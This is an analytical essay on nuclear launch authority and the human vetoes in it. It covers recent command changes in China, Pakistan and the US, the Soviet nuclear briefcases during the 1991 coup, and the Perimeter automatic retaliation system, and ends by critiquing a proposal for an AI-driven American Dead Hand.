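China's constitution gives Xi Jinping, as chairman, overall responsibility for the Central Military Commission. Any restraint the other members provided has weakened. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Wang Houbin, who had commanded the land-based missile force. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the head of the joint staff. That left Xi and one other member on the commission, which had seven members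 when his third term began. China has published no launch procedure, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these men could have blocked an order, but what happened to them gives their successors reason to think carefully before trying to block one.

Pakistan's 27th Amendment, passed in November 2025, gave the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, the new post of chief of defence forces. It abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, who had sat above the three services in nuclear matters. It also created a commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The prime minister still chairs the authority that formally decides on nuclear use, but the army chief now effectively chooses the officer who runs the nuclear forces. If the army disliked an order from the prime minister, the order would still have to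 pass through two generals. A general who wanted to use the weapons would have to get past fewer people outside the army than before. The amendment also gave officers of Munir's rank lifelong immunity from criminal prosecution.

North Korea's law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. It includes no right to object, and an officer who objected would risk severe punishment.

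### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Sole authority has not changed in American law, but President Trump has replaced several of the people who would advise him. In February 2025 he dismissed General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, without giving a reason. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, began replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the services, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to a commander-in-chief's orders. Hegseth had already taken away Milley's security clearance and bodyguards.

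None of this concerned nuclear weapons directly, and presidents have the right to choose their senior officers. But Kehler's defence of the system relied on experienced commanders and on lawyers who take part at every step. A president who appoints people less likely to object reduces the chance of a refusal later, and he can make those appointments in peacetime without changing the launch procedure.

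The duty to refuse also became a partisan dispute. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence agencies, released a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called this seditious, and the Pentagon began investigating one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain. The members had described the same duty that Kehler described to the Senate in 2017. Officers now have more reason to expect that their superiors will treat them as political opponents if they invoke it.

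The Congressional Research Service lists several bills that would limit the president's power to order a nuclear strike. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first made the oldest proposal before the 2016 election. It would require Congress to declare war before a first nuclear strike. The present procedure gives the defence secretary no duty before a launch, but another bill, H.R. 8902, would require the secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order in a war that Congress had not declared.

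## The Soviet nuclear briefcases in August 1991

Schlesinger and Milley worried about presidents who still had all their powers, but in August 1991 senior Soviet officials took those powers from their lawful president, Mikhail Gorbachev, while he was on holiday in Crimea. For about three days he could neither order nor forbid a nuclear launch. One of the plotters, the defence minister, had his own nuclear briefcase.

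The plotters called themselves the State Committee on the State of Emergency. They included Vice-President Gennady Yanaev, the prime minister, Defence Minister Marshal Dmitri Yazov and KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov. They wanted to hold the Soviet Union together and acted just before 20 August, when its republics were due to sign a treaty giving them more autonomy. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

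### Three briefcases and two networks

Gorbachev's briefcase held a portable terminal called the Cheget, which its owner could use to "prepare and issue authorization for the use of nuclear weapons". *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) describes the two communications networks behind it. Kavkaz connected the country's leaders while they decided whether to use nuclear weapons. It fed into Kazbek, a wider network that reached everyone involved in commanding the strategic forces (the long-range missiles, bombers and missile submarines). The Cheget sent only a permission, which other people and equipment had to turn into a launch.

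The Cheget came into service in 1983. By 1991 the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had one. Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor who investigated the coup, believed that the three briefcases were identical and that any of them could authorise a strike, according to *Whose Nuclear Button?* (The Moscow Times, 1992).

In Sokov's account in *Controlling Soviet/Russian Nuclear Weapons in Times of Instability*, the president's terminal had priority. The president could raise the alert level and, once the warning system had detected an American launch, send the codes that unblocked the launch command. The other two officials could normally use their terminals only to confer with him. But they could authorise a launch themselves if the forces were already on higher alert and the president's terminal had been out of contact for a long time.

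Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet specialist in nuclear targeting, described stricter rules to a US Senate subcommittee on 24 September 1991. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991), he said all three officials had to authorise nuclear use, except in retaliation, when launching would be "more automatic". He said the heads of the navy, the air force and the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles, also had to approve. If he was right, these commanders had a formal veto that the head of US Strategic Command lacks.

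The networks were designed with a surprise attack in mind. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a signal from the warning satellites would switch on Kazbek and its terminals during such an attack. The officers who looked after Gorbachev's terminal belonged to a General Staff unit whose job was to let him command the strategic forces during a sudden, massive strike.

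### From Foros to Moscow

Nine officers had travelled to Crimea with Gorbachev's terminal, six of them operators and three signals specialists. Three at a time stood a 24-hour watch in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his house at Foros. The others stayed at a military holiday centre in the nearby resort of Alupka, where they had no radio or television and had to borrow the manager's telephone. The officers were supposed to take orders only from the president, but KGB guards controlled who entered and left the compound.

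Stepankov and a fellow prosecutor, Yevgeny Lisov, later took testimony from several of these officers and published it in a book. The times below come from the passages Tsypkin translated. Those passages are the best evidence about the nuclear side of the coup, although witnesses in a criminal investigation had reason to play down their own roles.

At 16:32 on 18 August the crew's equipment signalled that all its links had failed, and the television screen went blank. The crew could still reach the government exchange at Mukhalatka by radio telephone. Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, who commanded the watch, asked to be connected to Moscow and learned that the exchange had no connection with anyone. At 16:35 his signals officer reported that the operators at the exchange would say only that there was a breakdown.

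At about 16:40 General Valentin Varennikov, the head of the ground forces and an active plotter, sent for Kirillov, who told him that the links were down. Varennikov answered that this was how it should be, that it would last 24 hours and that the president knew about it. The visitors left for the president's house only after this exchange, so Varennikov had apparently not yet spoken to Gorbachev.

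At about 17:15, Kirillov asked General Plekhanov, who ran the KGB's bodyguard service, what was going on. Plekhanov replied, "It's none of your business, keep on working." Kirillov then tried the direct line to Gorbachev, the one man whose orders he was supposed to follow, but it was also dead. Most of the visitors left within ten minutes, but KGB General Vyacheslav Generalov stayed and told Kirillov that if the crew's commander, Colonel Vasil'ev, entered the compound, he would not get out again.

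In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who headed the General Staff unit responsible for the president's terminal, heard about the failure some time after 17:00. He asked someone to look into it and went home as usual, according to The Moscow Times. At 7:45 the next morning, a duty officer told him that a rock slide 1.5 kilometres from Foros had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had already heard on the radio that the Emergency Committee had taken power, and he "understood what kind of a rock-slide" it was. He telephoned Foros, but the exchange in Yalta refused to connect him.

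Vasil'ev arrived at Foros that morning with the relief crew, unaware of the coup. A border guard colonel told him that his pass was no longer valid. When the colonel realised how little the officers knew, he gave them a transistor radio, on which they heard that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. They knew that he was well, because he was due to fly to Moscow that day and nobody had cancelled the flight. After more than an hour the colonel sent them back to Alupka.

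At 8:30 General Denisov, the head of the General Staff's operations directorate, ordered Boldyrev to bring the terminal and its crew to Moscow. Boldyrev replied that he could not reach them. Denisov made a call, and Ageev, a deputy chairman of the KGB, allowed Boldyrev to telephone his officers. Vasil'ev objected that he could not get the duty crew out of the compound, but Denisov promised that everything would be all right.

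The crew left Foros by 14:00, about 29 hours after starting a 24-hour watch. At 19:40 the officers took off for Moscow in the president's aircraft with a terminal that no longer worked, because someone had erased its magnetic memory. They handed over their equipment and personal weapons to General Staff representatives at the airport.

Sokov's account differs in part. He writes that Yazov learned on the morning of 19 August that the terminal was still at Foros and ordered it brought to Moscow, and that Boldyrev flew down to fetch it. Yazov may well have been behind Denisov's order. But the testimony is more reliable than Sokov on Boldyrev's movements, and according to it, Boldyrev telephoned from Moscow.

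### Who held the other terminals

Yazov, one of the coup's leaders, had his own Cheget. General Mikhail Moiseev, the chief of the General Staff, had the third, and his loyalties are disputed. Tsypkin calls him a supporter of the coup. The Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) also called him one on 22 August, but the newspaper published a correction the next day because nobody had established that he was. By then Gorbachev had said that Moiseev did not support the coup and had appointed him defence minister, but someone else held the post by 2 September.

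General Moiseev told the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was cut off, making all three briefcases useless, and that he had kept the politicians out of the system. The account reflects well on him, and he had a motive to give it because he was suspected of backing the failed coup.

Yanaev claimed to be acting president. Bruce Blair described succession rules under which Yanaev should have received a backup terminal if Gorbachev died or left office. Only the military could activate one, and there is no evidence that it did. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet rocket forces officer who wrote a book on nuclear command, reported that Yanaev was also denied access to Kazbek.

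Tsypkin also cites Yarynich's book for the claim that operators in Moscow deactivated Yazov's and Moiseev's terminals once Gorbachev's had gone. Sokov concludes almost the reverse, that the two remaining terminals gained full powers because the system registered the president as out of contact. His own description of the rules makes this doubtful, because the forces first had to be on a higher alert, and he does not explain who could have ordered that after Gorbachev lost his terminal.

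Both accounts could be partly right. If the operators acted only after the crew carried Gorbachev's terminal away on the afternoon of 19 August, the other two terminals might have worked for most of a day.

### What the force commanders did

Blair told the senators at the September hearing that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force had "decided among themselves to disobey any launch orders from the coup plotters". He was then studying the Soviet command system with Pavlov, so he had good contacts, but he had not been in Moscow's command posts during the coup. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the air force commander, recorded the commanders' doubts about the coup in his memoirs. Tsypkin credits the account of their agreement to block orders only to "well-informed sources", in a footnote that could refer to either Shaposhnikov's memoirs or one of Blair's books.

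One of the three, General Yuri Maksimov, the head of the rocket forces, may also have acted against the plotters. A *Chicago Tribune* report of 28 August 1991, reproduced on the blog Vukutu, said that American intelligence had overheard him ordering his mobile SS-25 missiles back to base from the field. Blair, the newspaper's source, took this as defiance because it lowered the missiles' readiness and cut their links to the plotters. Twenty years later, R. W. Johnson wrote in the *London Review of Books* that Maksimov had meant American satellites to see the move.

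Maksimov's motive is less certain than the order itself. He might also have wanted his missiles behind fences during a week of disorder, whichever side he favoured. He was not an obvious ally of the reformers. Earlier that year, according to The National Interest's *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, he had warned of an "unprecedented danger" if the non-Slavic republics became independent, a fear the plotters shared.

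Other forces seem to have gone on alert. Sokov reports that Igor Kudrin, who commanded a missile submarine, disclosed that on 19 August every strategic submarine in the Northern Fleet was ready to launch its missiles, even from the pier.

Kudrin spoke of this only about two decades later. An anonymous navigator from an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Far East, gave Sokov a more detailed account. At 7 a.m. Moscow time on 19 August, as television announced the coup, men from the 12th Main Directorate loaded nuclear bombs onto his regiment's Su-24 aircraft. He had never seen this done before. Each crew received one envelope with codes for arming the bombs and another with its target. An hour later the regiment moved to a lower state of readiness, in which it needed four hours to take off.

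Sokov infers that the plotters put the whole arsenal on alert and that one of them used a Cheget to do it. Two recollections only weakly support the first claim and do not establish the second, since a defence minister can send orders through ordinary channels. But if the navigator remembered correctly, the custodians handed over the bombs and the crews accepted them, although Shaposhnikov, their commander-in-chief, opposed the coup. In that case, whatever he had agreed with the other commanders did not stop the order.

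| Claim | Where it comes from | How much weight it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| The crew lost its links at 16:32 and left for Moscow the next day | Testimony of officers who were there | Strong |
| Yanaev never received a terminal | Blair's and Yarynich's research | Fairly strong; nobody has produced contrary evidence |
| Operators switched off the other two terminals | Yarynich's book | Moderate; Sokov's account conflicts with it |
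| Three commanders agreed to disobey | Blair's informants, and possibly Shaposhnikov's memoirs | Moderate |
| Moiseev changed the codes | Moiseev | Weak without other support |
| Aircraft near Khabarovsk loaded nuclear bombs | One anonymous navigator | Weak to moderate |

### Could the system work without Gorbachev?

Boldyrev told the prosecutors that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled "the whole system" of command over the strategic forces. This would mean that the plotters left themselves unable to use the system when they cut Gorbachev off. But Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that supervised the defence industry, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorisation, and Blair came to a similar conclusion.

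Pavlov's testimony offers one way to reconcile Boldyrev's and Maslyukov's accounts. If a first strike needed all three leaders but retaliation did not, Boldyrev could have been describing a first strike and Maslyukov a response to an attack. This fits what Maslyukov said, but Boldyrev's unit existed to let the president respond to a surprise attack, so he would hardly have called the whole system disabled if it still allowed retaliation.

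Sokov's rules suggest that the difference was one of timing. The system might have stopped working when Gorbachev's terminal went silent and then, after a delay, passed his authority to the two military men. That would fit a system designed to keep working if the president died. It does not resolve the problem of the earlier alert order, and the length of the delay is secret.

The difference between authorising and enabling a launch may be a better explanation. An authorising code conveys a leader's permission, while enabling codes let the missiles fire. An unnamed analyst told The Moscow Times that most Soviet systems "can physically be enabled without any need for authorization". Boldyrev, whose unit handled the president's permission, could truthfully have said that the authorising system was dead. Maslyukov could have been describing what the General Staff could still do, perhaps using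 Perimeter, the partly automatic system for ordering retaliation.

Moiseev's boast that all three briefcases were useless and that he was in complete control of the arsenal fits this explanation, since it makes sense only if his control did not depend on the briefcases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Unsanctioned Use of Russian Nuclear Weapons* reproduces a press account of a CIA assessment of the Russian system in the 1990s, which described much the same arrangement. According to the assessment, political leaders probably could neither launch without the General Staff's cooperation nor prevent the General Staff from launching on its own.

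| Account | First strike without Gorbachev | Retaliation without Gorbachev |
|---|---|---|
| Boldyrev | No | No |
| Pavlov | No | Probably yes |
| Sokov | Unclear | Yes, after a delay |
| Maslyukov | He spoke only of retaliation | Yes |
| Analyst quoted by The Moscow Times | Physically possible on most systems | Physically possible on most systems |

Both witnesses also had reasons to say what they did. Boldyrev had helped to remove the president's terminal, and his part looks more innocent if this left nobody able to launch. Maslyukov would have wanted foreign governments to know that the country had never been defenceless. Boldyrev went home on the evening of 18 August, which supports Maslyukov's version, because an officer who thought the country had just lost command of its missiles would probably have stayed. But he may have assumed that the fault was minor.

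The distinction between authorising and enabling explains the most evidence, though nobody outside the Russian military can confirm it. If it is correct, the three-man procedure bound the generals only as long as they chose to follow it.

### What prevented misuse

No public evidence shows that the plotters tried or wanted to launch anything. Kryuchkov later wrote that they had cut Gorbachev's lines to keep him from calling Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, or President Bush. The plotters left Gorbachev's terminal at Foros for almost a day, and it was blank when it reached Moscow. They would probably have taken better care of it if they had planned to use it.

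The plotters may still have found the weapons useful. If they did order the alert of 19 August, it could have warned the United States and NATO not to interfere while they took over, as Sokov suggests. Someone trying to entrench themselves in power might want nuclear weapons for this kind of protection, and the alert only required crews to load bombs and stand ready.

Equipment would probably have stopped Yanaev, who had no terminal and no access to Kazbek. It is less certain to have stopped Yazov and Moiseev, whose terminals may have worked for part of the time and whose staff may not have needed the terminals. Pavlov was confident that the plotters could not have fired intercontinental missiles, but less confident about the country's 15,000 or so smaller weapons, which had fewer locks. If the navigator was right, the Khabarovsk crews already had their arming codes, although a team from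 the weapons store still had to take the first arming step before take-off.

The commanders resisted partly because of who they thought would win. Tsypkin argues that the officers in charge of strategic weapons were in no hurry to give the highest symbol of state power to Yanaev, who was drunk throughout the coup and whose hands shook at his press conference. If they did, they risked Gorbachev's revenge or Yeltsin's anger. Yeltsin was resisting openly, and parliament had yet to confirm Yanaev. A more impressive usurper with parliament's approval might have received a working terminal within days.

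The army's conduct in the streets supports this reading. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) finds that the military did not mutiny, although Shaposhnikov later claimed that he had planned an air attack on the Kremlin if the plotters ordered an assault on the Russian parliament building, where Yeltsin was. The troops halted on the night of 20 August because Yazov told them to, after he heard how large the crowds were and Shaposhnikov advised him to stop. The next morning Yazov told Kryuchkov that he was "withdrawing from these games".

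The plotters' lack of interest in a launch is the best supported of the three explanations, and it also means that nobody tested the other two. Blair told the senators that he found it "unsettling" that the crucial obstacle had been individual commanders' opposition. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist and arms control expert, had said during the coup that "there are no safeguards in any country" if its top leaders become desperate.

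A false alarm may have been the greater danger. According to the press account of the CIA assessment, a Soviet military intelligence station in Cuba wrongly reported during the coup that American strategic forces had gone to their highest state of readiness. Most witnesses thought that only a retaliatory launch was possible without Gorbachev. If the warning system had then given a false warning of attack, the officials judging it would have included the defence minister, who was taking part in the coup.

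### The officers who let Gorbachev be cut off

None of the officers on Gorbachev's crew is known to have joined the plot, and Kirillov kept trying to restore the links. Even so, the crew left with the terminal on Denisov's orders, without hearing from the president. Refusing would have achieved little, because they would have been guarding a disconnected terminal in a compound full of KGB men.

Boldyrev and Denisov were freer to object. By the morning of 19 August, Boldyrev knew that the story of a rock slide was a lie, yet neither man is recorded as protesting that the KGB had cut the commander-in-chief off from his forces. Denisov instead got the KGB's permission for a call to the General Staff's own officers. Tsypkin attributes this deference to an almost superstitious fear of the secret police that had built up over decades. Military discipline also discouraged protest, since the defence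 minister was on the plotters' side.

A staff that waits for instructions from above is unlikely to start a nuclear war on its own. In August 1991 this habit helped the plotters, because the instructions came from men who were removing the president. According to Sokov, the takeover needed the cooperation of only three people: the KGB chairman, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, Moiseev. If Moiseev was not a plotter, two may have been enough, provided that everyone below them obeyed.

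### Gorbachev's assurance to Nunn

Before anyone had investigated, foreign governments were told that the Soviet nuclear arsenal was secure. On 21 August the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, said that the rocket forces had stayed under the control of "the competent bodies" (Los Angeles Times, *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms*, 1991), but he did not name them.

Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, met Gorbachev in Moscow on 2 September. According to the Soviet record of their meeting, in the National Security Archive's *Conversation with the U.S. Senator S. Nunn* (1991), Nunn asked whether Gorbachev was confident that control of nuclear weapons had been ensured during the three days. "Absolutely," Gorbachev replied. He said he had looked into the matter again and thought the system quite reliable, although he would probably take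 additional measures.

Gorbachev cannot have meant that he had been in control, since he had been unable to reach anyone. At most he could vouch for the General Staff. He also had a reason to sound confident, because he spent much of the meeting asking for American support and help in keeping the Soviet Union together. Nunn suggested that both countries consider a device to destroy missiles launched by accident or without permission, and Gorbachev agreed to discuss it. Three weeks later Pavlov and Blair told the Senate that Soviet missiles already carried explosive charges for this purpose.

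According to the National Security Archive (2021), Nunn left unconvinced and began working on an American aid programme. Three months later Congress and President Bush approved what became the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

The Soviet and Russian reforms dealt mostly with the president's isolation. In September 1991 Gorbachev's government moved the leaders' bodyguards out of the KGB, and on 24 December Yeltsin put government communications under a new agency that reported to him. Yeltsin received Gorbachev's terminal the next day. Under Vladimir Putin, the service that guards the president, which answers only to him, also took over his communications. These changes made it harder for the security services to cut off a president, but they gave no one a new way to stop a president from ordering a launch.

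The command system stayed the same, as far as outsiders know. If the president dropped out of contact, control would still pass to the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The arms control expert Alexei Arbatov proposed giving the chief's terminal to the prime minister, so that a second civilian would have one, but the government did not act on the idea.

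## Perimeter and other plans for automatic retaliation

A surprise attack on Moscow could have killed all three officials who held nuclear briefcases. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, so that it could still launch its missiles in retaliation if that happened.

More detailed accounts of Perimeter describe a partly automatic system that needs people at two points, though popular accounts often present it as a machine that could end the world without anyone's involvement. A leader switches it on in a crisis, and a bunker crew decides whether to fire. Almost everyone who would normally be in the chain of command between the leader and the crew loses the chance to refuse.

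### From activation to launch

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a former rocket forces officer who worked on the system and later wrote about it in his book on nuclear command. Two American journalists drew on him in 2009, David Hoffman in his book *The Dead Hand* and Thompson in the *Wired* article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. Because they share a source, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent accounts would be.

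According to a passage of Thompson's article reproduced in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), a blog post, Perimeter lay "semi-dormant" until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored a network of seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors and worked through a fixed sequence:

1. If the system was on, it looked for signs that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet soil.
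2. If it found them, it checked whether any links to the General Staff's war room still worked.
3. If a link worked and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down. Its designers assumed that surviving officials could then order a strike themselves.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

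In a passage quoted in a student's blog post, *The Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson wrote that the person on duty at Perimeter might be a minister sent there for the crisis or a junior officer. Accounts differ on how many people would be there. Beudot's student paper *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which relies on Hoffman's book, describes three duty officers in a spherical bunker deep under the Urals. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, refers to a single man with a launch button.

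If the crew acted, command rockets would take off from silos hardened against blast and electromagnetic pulses. In flight, they would broadcast coded launch orders to any surviving weapons. Missiles in silos would then launch even if their own crews were dead.

The Soviet military tested this last stage on 13 November 1984. According to *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009), a blog post that shares its title with Hoffman's book, a missile took off from the Kapustin Yar test site, and about forty minutes later an R-36M intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites observed the launch, but it attracted little attention.

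Sources disagree about when Perimeter entered service. The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, a newspaper opinion piece, gives 1983, while Beudot gives 1985. The later date is more likely because it follows the 1984 test. The Citizen piece also says Yarynich took a new post in 1984 to perfect the system, which still had flaws. Some parts may have been on duty by 1983, which would explain the earlier date.

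### Whether it can fire without a crew

Soviet engineers designed a trigger that needed no crew, but former officials disagree about whether the military ever installed it. The main evidence is a set of interviews that the Pentagon commissioned after the Cold War, published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than 30 years building and testing missile systems, told Hines in September 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger. Seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets if the leadership was dead or unable to communicate. Surikov's director and Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry, approved the design. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and Surikov said that the trigger "was never realized".

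Hines inferred that Akhromeev made this decision after becoming chief of the General Staff on 6 September 1984. If so, Akhromeev rejected the trigger either shortly before the November test or after it. That would fit with the rockets entering service with a crew instead of the automatic trigger. However, the record of Surikov's interview comes from Hines's notes, and Hines was guessing at the date.

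Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, compared Surikov's testimony with other interviews from the same study. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other interviewees said the military had deployed the automatic trigger but would activate it only in a crisis.

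The word "automatic" may account for part of this disagreement. A witness could have used it both for sensors that fire the rockets and for sensors that pass authority to a crew, since both work automatically up to a point. RAND, for example, calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without "oversight or real-time commands from national leadership", a description that would fit a system with three officers in a bunker.

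The dispute was also public. Blair revealed the system in the *New York Times* in October 1993 under the headline "Russia's Doomsday Machine", and Yarynich replied there with "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch".

On balance, the evidence suggests that Perimeter depended on a human crew in the 1980s. Yarynich had worked on the system, and Surikov agrees with Danilevich that the automatic trigger was rejected. Surikov had designed that trigger and had no obvious reason to invent its rejection. The current arrangement is much less certain. Yarynich told Thompson in 2009 that Perimeter was continually being upgraded, and he no longer knew whether the crew would press a button or turn some kind of key.

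Russian officials have confirmed that the system exists but have said little about how it works. General Sergei Karakaev, who commands the rocket forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Trump during an online quarrel how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's remark suggests that Russian politicians find the system's reputation useful, but it does not indicate whether Perimeter has a crew.

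### The vetoes that Perimeter bypasses

A normal Soviet launch order would have passed through many hands. Perimeter replaced most of these people with equipment.

| Link | Ordinary order | Perimeter, once switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Authorises a particular strike | Has already given permission in advance |
| General Staff | Turns the permission into a launch order | Bypassed; its silence is one of the conditions for a launch |
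| Rocket forces commanders | Pass on the order | Bypassed |
| Missile crews | Check the order and launch | Bypassed, because the command rockets launch the missiles directly |
| Bunker crew | None | Decides whether to launch the command rockets |

The most important veto that Perimeter removes is that of the missile crews. Beudot cites Hoffman's account of an accidental alert in which all but one of the Soviet officers concerned either did nothing or called headquarters to ask whether the order was genuine. Beudot considers avoiding such problems of "confusion and loyalty" an advantage of Perimeter, but the design also removes the hesitation that might stop a mistaken launch.

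For silo missiles, a single possible refusal, by the bunker crew, therefore replaces many. The strength of that veto depends on how many officers must act to launch the command rockets, which nobody has published. Suppose three officers are on duty and each independently refuses with probability 0.3. The rockets launch about 34% of the time if all three must act, and about 97% of the time if any one of them can launch the rockets alone.

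Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew would naturally press the button if every condition on its short checklist was met. Yarynich was less sure. He saw the crew as a last chance to refuse mass destruction, and he asked what the point of firing would be "if half the globe is already wiped out". When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

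The crew would have unusual reasons to refuse and almost no way to find out what had happened. An American general who doubts an order can ask for more information, as Kehler said he would. Perimeter's crew has authority only when the lines to the General Staff are dead, so the officers would probably have nobody to ask and would have to rely on sensors that could be wrong. RAND treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main ways an unintended nuclear war could start, alongside a false alarm from the early warning system and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia's borders.

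The sensors do at least prevent a communications failure alone from starting the process. On 18 August 1991, Gorbachev's nuclear terminal lost all its links. Under the rules that Thompson describes, even the loss of the link to the General Staff would not have given the bunker crew authority to launch, because no nuclear weapon had exploded.

Activation is the other human decision, but it commits a leader to less than ordering a strike does. He agrees only that a launch should be possible later, under conditions that may never arise. This resembles predelegation, except that equipment checks most of the conditions. Published accounts say that a "high official" could switch Perimeter on, but they don't specify which official or whether a second one had to agree.

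### Did Perimeter restrain Soviet leaders?

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who gets a warning of incoming missiles has only a few minutes to fire before they might destroy his forces and kill him. If he is confident that his side would still retaliate, he can switch on Perimeter and wait to see whether the warning is real. Alexander Zheleznyakov, another Soviet veteran whom Thompson interviewed, said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads", according to an excerpt in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

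A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let *q* be the chance that a warning is real and *s* the chance that retaliation would still follow if the leader waited. Assume that firing on a false alarm and failing to retaliate against a real attack are equally bad in his eyes. He then fires at once if *q*(1 − *s*) is greater than 1 − *q*, or in other words if:

*q* > 1 / (2 − *s*)

| Chance that retaliation survives a wait | How sure the leader must be before he fires on warning |
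|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

Most leaders would presumably consider starting a nuclear war by mistake worse than failing to retaliate, and that judgment would raise all the figures in the right-hand column. A leader who trusts Perimeter would still need much stronger evidence before firing than one who does not.

Yarynich's two arguments are in tension. He wanted leaders to feel sure of retaliation, but he also hoped that the bunker crew might refuse. If the rest of the system worked perfectly but the crew refused half the time, the leader's situation would be the one in the middle row. A crew with a real veto protects better against a mistaken launch, but it gives the leader less reason to wait.

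Soviet leaders had doubts about firing quickly. During a command exercise in 1972, a general saw Leonid Brezhnev tremble when asked to push a button, and Brezhnev checked with his defence minister that it was "definitely an exercise". According to Burr and Savranskaya, political leaders who had come to better understand the danger of nuclear war had pressed the military as early as the late 1960s to make retaliation possible by hardening silos and improving command systems, including the command rockets. This supports the view that the rockets were part of a move away from striking first.

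Surikov, however, told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was still to strike pre-emptively, mainly because the best-informed leaders did not believe their forces, including the communications and control systems, could absorb an attack and respond effectively. Leaders with such doubts would have had little reason to trust Perimeter enough to wait. Beudot thinks that Perimeter was a sensible choice, but also reports that launching on warning remained a main strategy on both sides afterwards.

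The secrecy around Perimeter may seem to support Yarynich, because a retaliation system cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it but can still reassure the leaders who own it. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator at the time, said nobody had told him about Perimeter, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey said he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that".

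But in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson also mentions other explanations for the secrecy, including Soviet habit and a fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. Perimeter's builders plausibly wanted to calm their leaders, but nobody has produced a case in which a leader held back because of Perimeter. The main witnesses had worked for the Soviet military or its missile and space programmes and had reasons to present the system as a force for peace.

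### The American rockets

The United States also built rockets that could broadcast launch orders. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System used a few missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. The last of these, Minuteman missiles in Missouri, stayed on alert until 1991. If an attack had destroyed the normal communications, a crew could have recorded an order and launched a rocket to broadcast it.

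The American rockets sent a message to crews, who could still veto a launch because they had to authenticate the message and launch their own weapons. Perimeter's rockets bypassed that veto by sending the launch command to the missiles. The nearest American equivalent to that part of Perimeter is the aircraft that can launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the crews on the ground do not. People operate the aircraft, and they need a valid order.

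The United States also had seismic and radiation sensors to detect nuclear explosions around the world. It never combined them with the rockets into a retaliation system because it feared accidents, according to a passage from Thompson's article quoted in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Lovegood, 2009).

### The case for an American Dead Hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in 2019 and again in a later article that the United States should build its own Dead Hand. They worried that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could shorten the warning time so much that an attack might cripple the command system before the president gave an order. They therefore proposed a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses chosen in advance, that could detect an attack and direct the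 nuclear forces quickly.

If an enemy believes that killing the president cannot prevent retaliation, it has less reason to try. But the comparison with Perimeter is misleading, because Perimeter, as its builders describe it, does not need to be fast. It waits for nuclear explosions and then for evidence that the General Staff has gone silent. A system that had to respond before the warheads landed would be acting on a warning, which Yarynich said Perimeter allowed leaders to avoid.

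The United States has other ways to make retaliation likely. Its submarines at sea are hard to find, and it has backup and airborne command posts that could send them an order. If a sudden strike could silence all those command posts, the government could add more or disperse them better and still leave people in charge.

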